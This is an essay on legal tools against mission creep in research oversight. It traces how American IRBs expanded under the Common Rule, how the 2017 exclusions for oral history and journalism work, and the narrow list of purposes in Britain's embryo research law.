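# Legal tools against mission creep in research oversight: exclusion lists, narrow mandates, limits on harms, and sunset clauses

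## What mission creep is and what drives it

Research oversight means that someone other than the researcher checks a study before it starts or while it runs. This is usually a board, committee or agency whose approval or assessment the research must obtain. Mission creep happens when such a body comes to cover more activities, count more harms or demand more than lawmakers intended when they created it. Drafters of laws can guard against it with tools such as lists of excluded activities, narrow statements of purpose, limits on the harms a reviewer may weigh, rules on who may change the scope, and expiry dates. These tools would matter a good deal to a body that reviewed work on advanced AI for catastrophic risk and had to stay on that subject for decades. Most of the experience with them comes from the university boards that review research on human beings in the United States.

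### What a review board does

The American boards grew out of scandal. In the best-known case, the Tuskegee study, which Babb retells in *Regulating Human Research*, researchers told African American men, most of them poor, that they had "bad blood" while following the course of their untreated syphilis. The researchers went on for decades without offering penicillin once it proved effective. The outcry led Congress to pass the National Research Act of 1974, which authorized regulations requiring committees to review federally funded research on human subjects. The Act also set up an expert commission, whose Belmont Report of 1979 rests on the principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

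Such a committee is called an institutional review board (IRB). It follows the Common Rule, a regulation that eighteen federal departments and agencies shared when the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) examined the system in *Regulation of Research on Human Subjects* (2013). The government revised the rule in 2017, and institutions have generally had to follow the revision since January 2019.

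A researcher who wants to test a drug or interview patients first writes a protocol, a plan of what will happen to the participants. A review board of at least five members, including a scientist, a nonscientist and someone from outside the institution, considers whether the risks are reasonable given the likely benefits, whether participants will give informed consent, and whether the researcher has chosen them fairly. The board then approves the plan, asks for changes or refuses. Under the rules AAUP described, the board also had to review each ongoing study at least once a year, and researchers complained that they needed its agreement before changing any procedure. The university must certify the board's approval to the government before the project can get federal money.

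Because of that condition, the boards have the power to approve research, not just to advise on it. An adviser who is slow, wrong or nosy does little harm, since the researcher can read the advice and carry on. When a board must approve the research, nothing can happen while its members deliberate, and a request for one more document stops the work until the document arrives. Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025) complain in *Science Is the Thing* that investigators without approval "must sit on their hands". According to the AAUP, the regulations also did not require universities to offer an appeal. A board that widens its scope therefore stops more research, whereas an advisory committee that does the same produces more paperwork.

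### Three forms of creep, and three things that resemble it

The most visible form of mission creep is the review of more kinds of activity. Susan Rose, who ran the University of Southern California's office for the protection of research subjects, gave an example in *Mission Creep*, a trade-press report on institutional review boards (IRBs). A man wanted to ask architects and engineers whether certain buildings would withstand an earthquake, and an IRB decided that it had to review his project. The regulation defines a human subject as a living individual "about whom" an investigator obtains data, but these experts would have provided information about the buildings, not about themselves.

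A board can also keep to its proper activities and count more harms. Robert Klitzman, who interviewed IRB members at length, found that they weighed long-term social harms although the regulations tell them not to, as Morris and colleagues report. And a board can hold both the activities and the harms steady while demanding more of each project. One of the same critics asked Yale's board to approve the use of a new PET scanner (a machine that images the body with radioactive tracers) in place of an old one. A reviewer replied that if he also meant to replace any MRI scanners, he would need approval from another committee. He had no such plan, but a formal comment requires a formal answer, and the answer requires another evaluation. Canada offers a cruder measure of rising demands. The national policy on research ethics grew by nearly 25 percent in its 2022 update, to 288 pages, according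 to University Affairs' *Beyond protection?*

The sociologist Kevin Haggerty, who sat on a Canadian research ethics board, gave mission creep its other common name in *Ethics Creep* (2004). He describes an oversight system that expands to new activities and institutions while regulating those it already covers more intensely. He traces both processes through the scope of the protocols, the boards' concept of harm, the rules on informed consent and the presumption that participants will stay anonymous. He also compares research with journalism, where people gather the same knowledge by the same means under quite different rules. *Regulating Creativity* (2007), an American law review article, similarly describes control that has expanded "broadly as well as deeply".

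Haggerty's two processes are hard to separate. Hammersley (2010), in *Creeping Ethical Regulation and the Strangling of Research*, discusses a new version of a British framework that closed an apparent loophole by no longer letting researchers skip the ethics committee on the ground that their project raised no significant ethical issue. Critics treated this as intensification, but it also sent more projects to committees. Dividing mission creep into activities, harms and demands is more useful to a drafter, because each calls for a different clause. A list of excluded activities would not stop a board that reviews only medical trials from starting to worry about the hospital's reputation.

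Two other things are easily mistaken for mission creep. The first is adaptation, in which a body applies its existing purpose to a new danger, as when a review board starts asking about genetic privacy once DNA sequencing has become cheap. Adaptation is hard to distinguish from creep, because a purpose as general as "protect participants" can cover almost anything, and most creep is presented as adaptation. The second is expansion by vote. If lawmakers decide that a body should cover more, the decision may be foolish, but they are entitled to make it.

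The last problem easily confused with mission creep is neglect of the original task, which can occur in a body that never goes beyond its mandate. Critics of the IRBs say that it accompanies creep. C. K. Gunsalus of the University of Illinois was using the phrase "mission creep" by 2004, in an essay subtitled "Over-Regulating While Under-Protecting Human Subjects of Research". According to the University of Illinois News Bureau's summary, she argued that boards were reviewing very low-risk dealings between people while surgeons trying out new devices and biotechnology companies running genetic tests escaped regulation.

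### The case against the boards and the reply

Gunsalus and colleagues expanded that argument into a white paper, *Improving the System for Protecting Human Subjects: Counteracting IRB "Mission Creep"*, which the Center for Advanced Study at Illinois released in late 2005. The university's announcement, *Boards that oversee human-subject research need overhaul*, presented the problem as a threat to academic freedom. The American Historical Association (2006), which had its own dispute with the boards over oral history, summarized the argument as being that boards with creeping missions spend their effort on low-risk research, reject proposals unnecessarily, and so take resources from the risky research that needs watching. The white paper recommended collecting data on the size of the problem, sorting proposals by risk so that not all get the same scrutiny, and removing some methods, especially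 journalism and ethnography, from review entirely. Many of these steps needed no change in the regulations. In 2006 the group made many of the same points in *Science*, and a federal advisory committee appointed a panel to look into the matter.

The white paper described a mechanism for mission creep and many grievances, but it did not measure how common the problem was, and its first remedy was to collect data. Measurement since then has been patchy. Gallagher-Mackay and colleagues surveyed 620 faculty members and students in the social sciences and humanities across Canada. Of those who answered, 78 percent said that ethics review deterred them from undertaking research, including minimal-risk research. Among faculty members, 58 percent said they had advised graduate students to avoid research with primary data. People with a grievance are more likely to respond, so the percentages probably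 overstate how widespread these views are. Still, they suggest that ethics review keeps some studies from being proposed, a loss that boards' own records would not show.

Morris and colleagues write two decades after the white paper and in a less patient tone. Much of their evidence is their own disputes with their boards, which they chose as illustrations rather than as a sample. In one, a research participant who cannot sense touch, a law school graduate, wanted to be called Kim in publications, but a board insisted on "AA". Morris and colleagues see this as disrespect in the name of respect for persons, and it is difficult to disagree.

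Their proposal is a set of ten principles, the "Mudd Code", named after the auditorium at the University of Southern California where they first presented it. Four concern transparency. Boards should deliberate in public, finish reviews quickly (the suggested standard is three weeks), name the reviewer behind each comment, and let investigators rate reviewers. Two concern justification. A board must tie every demand to autonomy, beneficence or justice, or drop it, and must follow a participant's informed preferences whenever possible. The last four limit how far boards should go to reduce risk. The ultimate goal is discovery, not zero risk. Practices below a preset threshold of minimal risk fall outside the board's mandate, and experts in the discipline help judge which risks are minimal. The board may not reopen scientific questions that peer reviewers have settled. The authors also want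 a science advocate at every meeting.

The code's drafting has weaknesses. It places practices under the threshold "outside the IRB's mandate", but in the next sentence they are "entitled to expedited review", which is still review. Institutions would set the threshold themselves, though the proposal blames them for overreach. The duty to cite autonomy, beneficence or justice would stop little, because those terms are so broad.

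*Mission Creep* (2006), a blog post defending the boards, objects that the white paper treats protection from risk as the primary purpose of review. It argues that risk falls under beneficence, which is only one of the Belmont Report's three principles. Even innocuous research can treat people disrespectfully or choose them unfairly, so the post concludes that all research needs some independent review. On this broad reading of Belmont, reviewing a harmless questionnaire is part of a board's job.

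The defenders' stronger argument is that wider review followed real harms outside medicine. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram led volunteers to believe that they were giving a stranger painful electric shocks. The sociologist Laud Humphreys watched men having sex in public toilets, traced them through their license plates, and later interviewed them at home under the pretense of a health survey. If exposed, the men could have lost their jobs or been jailed. Philip Zimbardo had to stop his simulated prison at Stanford in 1971 after six days because the student guards were mistreating the student prisoners. None of this was medical research, so a law confined to medicine would not have covered it.

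These cases justify review of some social research, but it is less clear that they justify review of nearly all of it. The Common Rule as it stood in 2013 made a distinction that fits Humphreys closely: it exempted interviews and observation of public behavior unless the researcher recorded who the people were and disclosure could expose them to legal liability or damage their finances, employability or reputation. Critics mostly objected to review of interviews that qualified for this exemption, and to boards that would not let researchers judge for themselves whether it applied. Guta and colleagues (2013) argue in *Resisting the Seduction of "Ethics Creep"* that the creep story leaves out complexity and contradiction in the boards' work. They draw on the philosopher Michel Foucault and on a study of how community-based research fares in ethics review.

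### What pushes a reviewer outward

Mission creep can occur even when no one wants more power. Its plainest driver is an imbalance of blame. If a participant dies in a study, the board's signed approval is on file, whereas a board that delays a study until it collapses usually leaves no evidence of harm. Peggy Mason, who co-wrote the Mudd Code, wanted to test whether lightning permanently alters nerve conduction, and a group of students who had been struck on a hiking trip would be on campus for only a short time. Approval never came, and the project collapsed. Nobody will investigate the board for the missing result, and nobody can say what it was worth. Rose called the resulting habit "fear of missing something", and it leads boards to review when in doubt.

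Sanctions make this fear an institutional concern. According to Babb, faculty volunteers ran the boards with perhaps one clerk until the late 1990s. Then new scandals set off a wave of federal enforcement, regulators disciplined several prominent institutions, and universities hired more staff. By 2007, more than half of the respondents to a survey of the field reported at least three full-time staff in their IRB offices, and the median cost of running a board at an academic medical center was $781,224 a year.

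The form of enforcement matters as much as its severity. The federal Office for Human Research Protections had twenty-two employees to oversee more than ten thousand boards, and it usually audited only when it learned of a problem. Its auditors had no power to set ethical precedents, so they mainly checked whether boards had followed procedure and kept records. A university can fail such an audit for keeping too few records, but it seems unlikely to fail for asking too much of researchers. Babb argues that the professional staff made compliance faster and cheaper than volunteers could have. But they also write "best practices" that spread from one university to the next and sometimes win official endorsement, so a demand can become standard without any change in the law.

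Vague terms make it easier for the other drivers to expand oversight. The Common Rule defines research as systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", and Rose found that boards took "generalizable" to cover anything that someone published or put on a conference poster. The rule's structure magnifies the effect. As AAUP points out, government regulation normally lists what is forbidden and leaves the rest free, whereas the Common Rule lists what is exempt and sends all other human-subjects research to the board. Every doubtful or novel case therefore goes to the board. Most universities had also chosen to apply the system to studies without federal money.

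Mission creep could also occur in a board with clear terms and no fear of auditors. In experiments that Morris and colleagues describe, Levari and colleagues (2018) gave mock review boards invented proposals and gradually reduced the share of unethical ones. The reviewers kept flagging about the same percentage by stretching their idea of what was unethical. Nothing was at stake in these laboratory experiments, so they cannot show how much of the creep in real boards has this cause. If the effect does carry over, a board that succeeded in reducing the number of dangerous proposals would come to see more harmless ones as dangerous. A body that watches for rare catastrophes would be especially prone to this because it would see hardly any true cases.

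Jessica Hehman and Catherine Salmon, former IRB chairs at the University of Redlands, count less innocent motives among the causes of mission creep, including political dislike of a study, jealousy among colleagues, and universities' desire to protect their brand. Nobody has measured how common these motives are.

### Drift by an agency and change by a legislature

Political scientists use the principal-agent problem to explain why a body can move away from its law and stay there. Lawmakers (the principals) hand a task to an agency (the agent) that has aims of its own. Suppose that the House, the Senate and the president rate the strictness of research review from 0 to 10. The House wants 3, the Senate 5 and the president 8, and they settle on 5. If the agency then enforces the law at 7, both chambers would like to return to 5, but the president prefers 7 and will veto the bill (leaving aside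 the two-thirds vote that overrides a veto). The agency is safe anywhere between 3 and 8, because any correction would leave one of the three worse off, and that one could block it. Only beyond 8 would all three agree to pull the agency back.

This is agency drift, also called bureaucratic drift, and it makes Congress's power to fix problems later a weak safeguard. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989) conclude that the coalition behind a law has to protect its bargain in advance through the agency's structure and procedures, which determine who decides, with what resources, on what evidence, and under what court review. Congress did something similar in 1977, when it wrote a special rulemaking procedure into the Clean Air Act in place of the general one.

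Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle, commenting in the same issue of the *Virginia Law Review*, pointed to a second danger, which they called coalitional drift. A later legislature may want something different from the agency, and can get it by amending the law or, less visibly, through budgets and oversight hearings. Reducing one danger tends to increase the other. Close supervision by lawmakers keeps an agency from wandering, but it also lets later lawmakers, who did not make the original bargain, change what the agency does. Insulating the agency protects the bargain from them but leaves the agency freer to wander.

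The boards fit the model loosely. Their members work for universities, their federal overseer is tiny, and the agents closest to the research are several steps removed from Congress. Still, the distinction between drift and a change of aim helps classify cases. When boards reviewed conversations with architects about earthquakes, that was drift, because Congress never voted for such review. A new statute requiring it would be a change of aim, and a rule written to restrain reviewers would not prevent that change.

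A remit tight enough to prevent all creep risks nearly the opposite failure, which some political scientists call "drift". In drift, the text of a policy stays fixed while the world changes, and the policy stops doing what its makers wanted. This risk grows the longer the remit has to last.

A statute can define its terms and reverse a default so that doubtful cases fall outside its scope. It can perhaps change what auditors punish. It is much less clear whether it can do anything about reviewers' fear of making one bad approval, or about people's tendency to count more things as dangerous as real danger declines. The question to ask of the precedents is which of these drivers legal text can affect.

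## Lists of excluded activities: oral history and journalism in the Common Rule

Vague terms are the driver of mission creep that drafters can most easily fix, and the bluntest fix is an exclusion, a provision that names an activity and puts it outside the law. The Common Rule excludes activities through its definition of "research". Review boards have authority only over research, so once the rule states that an activity is not research, it imposes no duties on the people doing it. A historian whose work is excluded doesn't have to submit a form or get the board's approval. Drafters of recent American AI laws have put the same kind of exclusion in their definitions of catastrophic risk.

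An exemption is weaker than an exclusion. It frees an activity that the law covers from some or all of the requirements if certain conditions hold, and at most American universities someone other than the researcher decides whether they do. The University of Maine told its staff and students in *Information About Oral History Activities* that "'Exempt' does not mean a review is not required." Since 2019 some exemptions have also required a "limited review," in which the board's chair or a delegate judges whether the study protects privacy well enough, as Walch-Patterson (2020) explains in *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review*.

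An exemption can reduce paperwork while still leaving the reviewer to decide which projects qualify. An exclusion lets researchers make that decision themselves, which is why historians wanted one. Neither affects what a board may consider once a project is properly before it. The Common Rule covers that separately, for instance by directing boards not to consider the long-range effects of applying new knowledge.

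### Exemptions that did not hold

The exemptions predate the name "Common Rule". In 1979 the federal health department published two draft versions, and the National Academies' *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language* reprints both. One defined them by method, such as anonymous surveys and the observation of public behavior. The other named kinds of survey work that posed little or no threat to privacy, including "journalistic research" and "historical research". The final rule of January 1981 defined the exemptions by method, and the regulation did not name the two disciplines for another 36 years.

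In the notice accompanying its 1981 rule, the Department of Health and Human Services called the exemptions a "major deregulation" that put most social science projects outside its jurisdiction (HHS 1981). It expected the boards' workload to fall significantly and their attention to shift to the projects that most deserved it. The department also limited the rule to research it funded. An earlier draft would have covered all human-subjects research at any institution that took the department's research money, but most commenters on this provision objected, and the department's general counsel advised that the National Research Act gave no clear mandate for it.

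Both limits failed. The department still wanted universities that sought its money to show that they would protect research subjects whoever paid for the work. A university could do this by ticking a box on its compliance form, which extended the federal rules to all of its research. The government removed the box only in the 2017 revision, and a university may still apply the rules to all of its research as its own policy.

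The exemption for interviews also became narrower. Under the 1981 text, an interview study lost its exemption only if the notes identified the person, disclosure could harm them, and the study dealt with sensitive aspects of their own behavior, such as drug use or illegal conduct. The 1991 test, which still applied in 2013, dropped the third condition and added damage to reputation to the harms that counted. Suppose a nurse, on tape and under her own name, criticizes the hospital that employs her. That interview was exempt under the 1981 text because it did not touch on any sensitive behavior of hers, but not under the 1991 text, because she could lose her job over what she said. Oral historians normally name the people they record and do not promise to shield them, so much of their work lost the exemption under the new wording.

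From the mid-1990s, according to the American Historical Association (2017), boards increasingted asked to see interviewing plans. Some told researchers to submit their questions in advance, promise anonymity, or destroy tapes and transcripts. In 1998 the department's revised list of research eligible for expedited review, a faster procedure for work of minimal risk, included "oral history". A note explained that the list covered only research that was not exempt. Many readers concluded that oral history must be research.

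### The letter of 2003

Two historians, Linda Shopes and Donald Ritchie, took the problem to the federal Office for Human Research Protections and drafted a policy statement. In September 2003, the office's associate director for regulatory affairs agreed that oral history interviewing, "in general", was not designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, so it was not research and boards did not need to review it (Carome 2003). The policy statement argued that historians explain a particular past and do not look for predictive laws. They choose narrators for their connection to the events and suit the questions to each one, whereas a survey researcher gives one questionnaire to a random sample.

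In his letter, Carome spoke only for the health department, one of many agencies that have adopted the Common Rule. He also noted that research on human subjects sometimes includes oral history interviews, and that a board would have to review such a study unless it was exempt.

Boards wrote to ask what "in general" meant, and that autumn the office answered with examples, which Maine posted for its own researchers. The office said that recording Holocaust survivors for a museum, only to preserve their stories, was not research, but that interviewing Gulf War veterans to draw conclusions or inform policy was. It also considered it research to record surviving Negro Leagues players for an archive for future researchers, because the purpose was to collect data for research. The office added that it had not drafted the historians' statement and that the statement was not its guidance.

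The baseball example undid most of the concession. Rosenzweig (2006), then vice president for research at the American Historical Association, pointed out to the office that historians archive all their interviews, because archiving is how they check one another's work. The office's test therefore counted oral history as research unless it was done carelessly. He also thought it made little sense to separate interviews that document experience from interviews that lead to conclusions, since any interview can do both. In January 2004 the office reaffirmed its original agreement by email and said it would consider writing formal guidance. Two years later it had not written any.

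In *Clarification of OHRP's Position on Oral History Information*, Carome (2005) tried again to clarify the matter, rejecting the view of many boards that oral history always counts as research. Some had relied on the 1998 list, but he pointed out that it also includes blood samples and electrocardiograms, which doctors use mostly outside research. But he compared oral history to a chest X-ray, which is not research in itself and comes under review when someone uses it in a study. He wrote that he could have issued a similar statement about many activities.

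The comparison is sound, and it shows why the letter could not serve as an exclusion. The letter was an official's prediction of how the existing definition would usually apply. It removed nothing from the law's scope, and any board that wanted to follow it had to check whether the prediction held for each project. Maine's board drew that conclusion. It agreed that most oral history was probably not research, but it declined to adopt a general policy to that effect and kept deciding case by case.

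The letter also did not reach many of the people who needed it. In the summer of 2005, the association's staff looked at the review policies that 252 universities and colleges had posted online. Only 11 mentioned any of the office's statements on oral history. Ten others explicitly discussed oral history's status, typically using the terms of the autumn 2003 examples.

### What the agencies did in 2017

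In July 2011 the government began revising the whole rule with an advance notice, HHS's *Human Subjects Research Protections* (2011), which requested comment on how to protect subjects better while reducing "burden, delay, and ambiguity" for investigators. One of its many other questions was whether the rule should cover fields such as classics, history, literature and journalism.

The full notice of proposed rulemaking (NPRM) followed in September 2015 and contained eleven exclusions. PRIM&R, an American association for people who work in research ethics, sorts them into three groups in *Unpacking the NPRM*: activities that were not research, research of inherently low risk, and low-risk research that other laws already regulated. Oral history, journalism, biography and historical scholarship were in the first group. The government's reasoning, quoted in the Petrie-Flom Center's *NPRM Freedom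 for Historians If They Can Keep It* (2015), went beyond the old argument about generalizable knowledge. The government argued that biographers have a duty to portray people accurately, and that protecting those people from public scrutiny can interfere with that duty. On this view, the Common Rule's ethics did not suit such work, whatever the level of risk.

About 375 comments discussed the exclusions, and many were critical. According to the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), the official notice of the final rule, commenters complained that exclusions overlapped with exemptions, and that the proposal did not say who would decide whether an activity qualified or whether the decision would be recorded. The agencies dropped the separate list in the final rule of January 2017. Four of the eleven proposed exclusions became exemptions, including the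 one for surveys, interviews and the observation of public behavior. Researchers might have decided for themselves whether an exclusion applied, but a university can insist on checking whether a study is exempt, and some exemptions require limited review. The agencies abandoned three other proposed exclusions, which covered quality improvement (hospitals testing better ways to deliver care), internal program improvement, and certain studies of tissue samples without identifiers.

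The final rule moved the remaining four into the definition of research, at 45 CFR 46.102(l), as activities "deemed not to be research". The first is "scholarly and journalistic activities", such as oral history, journalism, biography, literary criticism, legal research and historical scholarship, "that focus directly on the specific individuals about whom the information is collected". The others are public health surveillance, the collection and analysis of information for criminal justice purposes, and authorized operational activities in support of national security missions. The final rule doesn't call these activities exclusions, and Walch-Patterson writes that it included none, but a project it deems not to be research is as fully outside the rule as an excluded one would be.

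*United States of America Frees Oral History*, by Zachary Schrag, a historian who helped write the 2013 AAUP report, points out an improvement on the 2015 proposal. The proposal excluded four named pursuits, while the final text excludes a kind of activity and gives the names only as examples. A literary critic or law professor who interviews people can therefore use the exclusion. Several commenters had also questioned whether the condition about specific individuals applied to all four pursuits or only to historical scholarship, and the final text makes clear that it applies to every excluded activity.

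### "Focus directly on the specific individuals"

Whether an activity is excluded now depends on that condition. In July 2018 the Office for Human Research Protections published nonbinding guidance on it, which HHS still posts with the label "Draft". According to the draft, an activity in any field qualifies if it gives an accurate portrait of the people concerned and does not extend the findings to others. Even a medical case report could qualify if its purpose is to describe one patient's unusual complaint. Most ethnography does not qualify, because ethnographers want to learn about a community as well as the individuals they talk to.

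The regulation's text makes the exclusion depend on where the activity is focused, but the draft makes it depend on whether the researcher means to generalize. Boards and historians had been arguing over that question since the 1990s, and the exclusion was supposed to make it unnecessary. The 2003 dispute is now about what the exclusion covers, though historians start from a better position because oral history is the first example in the text.

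If a library records the life stories of two hundred retired miners, the recording should be excluded from the rule, since each interview concerns the person who gives it. If a sociologist codes the transcripts thirty years later to find out what makes a strike succeed, her study is not excluded, because she has no interest in any particular miner. The preamble to the 2017 rule treats public health data in the same way, placing surveillance outside the rule but not a later genetic study of the samples. In practice, the rule may impose little on the sociologist, because it protects only living people, covers existing records only where they are private and identifiable, and exempts the secondary use of public information. The archive's own status is harder to settle if the library had her study in mind when it began. Under the 2003 examples, an archive built for future research was research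 from the first interview. The 2017 text does not repeat this, but the draft guidance does not withdraw it either.

Journalism is on the list of examples, but on the draft's reading the exclusion doesn't cover a newspaper's poll of a thousand residents about the police, because the residents are chosen to represent everybody else and the newspaper has no interest in any one of them. The exclusion would cover a profile of one police chief. The newspaper can run its poll anyway, since it has no federal research grant and no review board. A journalism professor who runs the same poll has to rely on the exemption for surveys, which means asking her university.

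The official texts are not quite consistent about biographies of groups. The preamble to the final rule contrasts work on specific individuals with work that generalizes "to other individuals". By that test, a book about all nine members of a city council during a riot is excluded from review, because it generalizes to nobody else. But the draft guidance also removes from the exclusion any activity meant to draw generalizations "about such individuals or a population of which they are members". If the author concludes that the councillors were mostly frightened of their own voters, she has generalized about such individuals and would need board review under that wording. It seems unlikely that the officials meant this, but a cautious administrator could read it that way.

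The revised rule may even have left political scientists worse off. The old rule exempted interviews with elected or appointed officials on any topic, and the revised rule dropped that exemption. Schrag quotes the government's assurance that the new exclusion would serve people who want to hold specific officials up to scrutiny. It does, but a scholar who interviews thirty named legislators to learn how legislatures work is not scrutinizing any specific official, and now has to qualify for the general exemption for interviews. If the legislators' answers are both identifiable and damaging, the study needs limited review.

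### What universities did with the text

Iowa State University's *IRB Guidance for Oral History, Journalism, Biography, and Historical Scholarship Projects* (2020) shows the exclusion working more or less as its supporters hoped. Researchers whose projects do not meet the federal definition of research do not need to apply for IRB approval. Those who are unsure can take an online test, which also produces a document for anyone who wants proof. In the university's examples, a biographer who interviews a governor, her aides and her opponents for a book on her term in office needs no approval. The biographer would need approval to use the same methods to study how race and gender affect women of color in such posts.

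The same guidance shows how a university can restore oversight of some activities that the regulation excludes. Iowa State counts as generalizable any activity that attempts to "draw conclusions based on the data", which describes every history book. It also requires approval of interviews for a student's thesis or dissertation, though the regulation does not distinguish theses from other scholarship. A doctoral student writing a biography could therefore need her university's approval even if she reasonably thinks the federal text excludes her work.

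The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, home of the 2005 white paper on mission creep, had still not settled its policy when it revised its page *Scholarly and journalistic activities* in March 2026, more than seven years after the new rule took effect. Until campus guidance arrives, the page refers researchers to a passage from a 2021 textbook for review boards. According to the textbook, the federal draft requires that an activity be done "solely" for its scholarly or journalistic purpose, a word that does not appear in the draft. But the textbook also treats interviews recorded solely for a public archive as outside the rule. Historians would welcome that reading, which reverses the baseball example of 2003, though the draft does not discuss archives. Illinois researchers are therefore relying on a commentator's account of an unfinished document, although the regulation itself states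 the exclusion in one sentence.

The exclusion's effect on the number of reviews is hard to measure. Five and a half years after the revised rule took effect, exempt protocols at Department of Veterans Affairs research facilities had risen by 259 percent, and protocols that needed continuing review had fallen by 44 percent. Those changes reflect wider exemptions and looser rules on continuing review, not the exclusion. If the exclusion works, excluded projects produce no record for boards to count. A fair test would require asking historians what they did, or comparing the number of oral history projects that boards handled before and after 2019.

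### Two Nordic statutes

Denmark's act on research ethics committees, by contrast, covers only health research, so it needs no exclusion for historians. Within health research, questionnaire studies and studies of medical registers generally have to go to a committee only if they involve human biological material. Researchers know before they begin whether they will be handling blood or tissue, and a committee can check this without asking what they intend to do with their findings. But the rule does not follow harm very closely, since a questionnaire about suicide or abuse can distress people more than a blood test does.

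Sweden's 2003 act on ethical review has no comparable exclusion for questionnaires. For most social scientists, the need for approval depends on whether a project handles sensitive personal data, such as data on health, religion or political opinions. At first the act covered such data only where participants had not given explicit consent. Parliament removed that limit in 2008, so a scholar who records a party activist's memories may now need approval even if the activist agrees. The act's reach has drawn criticism from researchers and proposals for reform. Parliament widened the scope deliberately, so a list of exclusions in the 2003 act would not have prevented the change, because parliament could have amended the list too.

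### What a list gives and what it costs

The main argument for a list is that it gives researchers something to cite. In 2005 a historian in dispute with her review board needed a copy of a letter that the board had probably never seen, and the board could answer with a later email. Now she can cite the regulation itself. A list can also help with fear of blame, as well as vague terms, because an administrator who fears an audit can cite the same sentence to the auditor. It does little when a university chooses to review excluded work under its own policy, as Iowa State does with dissertations.

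The main argument against exclusion lists is that readers may infer that the law covers everything the list leaves out. Lawyers call this inference *expressio unius* and apply it to lists of exceptions in particular. The exclusion for quality improvement proposed in 2015 failed for this reason. It applied only to work that put an "accepted practice" into effect. Hospitals constantly make small changes that they don't regard as research, and one hospital told the government that the proposal seemed to "designate all other quality activities as research by default". Most of the roughly 90 comments on the point supported some exclusion for quality improvement, but the agencies dropped this one because they feared it would obstruct work that had never needed review.

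A few commenters asked the government to add ethnography to the examples of excluded activities. The government declined, explaining that ethnographic studies whose findings apply to a community are research. Before 2017, an anthropologist could argue that her work, like a historian's, was about particular people in a particular place. That argument is much harder to make now because the list includes historians' work and the preamble places hers outside it.

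Drafters can weaken the inference that an unlisted activity is research. The scholarly category begins its examples with "e.g.", and the draft guidance confirms that other activities can qualify. But the four categories themselves are a closed list, and the rule has no sentence stating that leaving an activity off the list is no evidence that it is research. Such a sentence would be easy to add, and it might have saved the proposed exclusion for quality improvement.

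Lists also go out of date. The limit to accepted practice would soon have become outdated. The hospital, for example, wanted to test on-screen alerts that warn doctors as they work in a patient's electronic record, and there was no accepted practice for that. When the government proposed an official list of minimal-risk activities, to be updated at least every eight years, a research university replied that a useful list would need updating at least yearly. The government put the idea aside. The list of expedited research that caused so much trouble for oral historians is still the one from 1998. A drafter can avoid this problem by describing a kind of activity, as the 2017 text does, so that new fields qualify as they appear. But the description then needs interpreting, mostly by reviewers. Denmark's criterion avoids both problems because it is about a physical material, but few subjects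 have such a convenient boundary.

Some commenters objected to all exclusions because they thought researchers would abuse them. One patient advocacy group warned that investigators would present research as administration to avoid the rules. Others feared that a future study like Tuskegee might go ahead as public health surveillance. The government answered that the Tuskegee researchers had intervened in their subjects' treatment, so the study could not count as surveillance. That is correct, but someone has to check whether a study is surveillance, and an exclusion removes the person whose job was to check. The danger is greatest where the body that benefits from an exclusion also decides what it covers, as in the national security category, where each agency determines which of its own operations qualify. Most of the roughly 60 comments on the criminal justice and intelligence exclusions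 opposed them, but the agencies kept both, saying that they only made existing practice explicit.

The list is also vulnerable because the agencies can change it without Congress. The Common Rule is a regulation, and Congress did not vote on the revision, although Walch-Patterson describes President Obama as signing it into law. Sixteen agencies announced the revision together after a process of more than five years, then delayed the compliance date from January 2018 to January 2019. This slow process gives the exclusion some protection, since a hostile later administration would have to publish a proposal, take comments and get the other agencies to agree. The agencies could delete the sentence on oral history by the same procedure that added it, and they could narrow its effect much sooner by finishing the draft guidance.

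## Narrow mandates: laws that list the purposes a body may serve

The Common Rule's exclusions list what review boards must leave alone. A narrow mandate instead lists the purposes for which a body may act, and the body has no power to act for any other. A new kind of study goes to the board under the Common Rule, but it stays outside a narrow mandate until someone extends the mandate. The doubtful cases that lead to mission creep should then fall outside the body's reach, at least on paper.

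### Five purposes and fourteen days

Britain has limited research on human embryos to a list of permitted purposes for more than thirty years. Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, anyone who creates or uses a human embryo outside the body needs a license from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). Originally, the HFEA could license a research project only if it thought the work necessary or desirable for one of five purposes: better treatment of infertility, knowledge of the causes of congenital disease, knowledge of the causes of miscarriage, better contraception, and ways of detecting gene or chromosome abnormalities in embryos before implantation. The HFEA also had to be satisfied that the project needed embryos. Each license covered one project at one site under one named supervisor, for at most three years. A scientist who wanted to use embryos to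 study Parkinson's disease could not get a license, because the work served none of the five purposes.

Parliament added a limit that no purpose could override. Nobody may keep or use an embryo after the appearance of the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the start of the body's axis, and the law presumes that the streak has appeared after fourteen days at the latest. Hansard's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Bill* records that Lord Kilbracken wanted to simplify the clause during the 1990 debate by deleting the reference to the streak. The Lord Chancellor opposed him because the streak may appear before the fourteenth day. The clause therefore kept both the biological test and the fourteen-day maximum, after which nobody can dispute whether the streak has appeared. Parliament kept the limit when it revised the law in 2008. Until 2016 the limit had little effect on research,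 because nobody had kept a human embryo alive in a dish for nearly two weeks.

The 1990 Act's list of purposes limits what the HFEA can permit. Because embryo research without a license is a crime, every purpose that Parliament adds makes more research legal. Critics of review boards want to restrain the reviewer, which would take a list of the only purposes for which it may refuse a project, delay it or attach conditions. The Act has no such list, and it gives the HFEA a broad power to attach conditions to a license, so the HFEA could demand more and more of an approved project without leaving its mandate. With either kind of list, somebody has to decide what the words cover, so the British experience of interpreting one is relevant to both.

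### How the list grew

Parliament allowed ministers to add purposes by regulation, but only for research that would increase knowledge about the creation and development of embryos or about disease, or allow such knowledge to be applied. By 2000 scientists hoped to treat disease with tissue grown from embryonic stem cells, but the five purposes did not cover research toward that goal. An expert group under the government's Chief Medical Officer reported that August. According to DRZE, a German reference center for bioethics, the House of Commons approved new regulations on 19 December and the House of Lords on 22 January 2001. They took effect on 31 January. *The Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Research Purposes) Regulations 2001* added three purposes: increasing knowledge about the development of embryos, increasing knowledge about serious disease, and applying such knowledge in treatments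 for serious disease.

In 2001, ministers used most of their power to add purposes to the list all at once. They could add purposes concerning disease or the creation and development of embryos, and they added serious disease and embryo development. Almost any experiment on an embryo seems likely to teach something about how embryos develop, so the list screened out much less research after 2001 than before.

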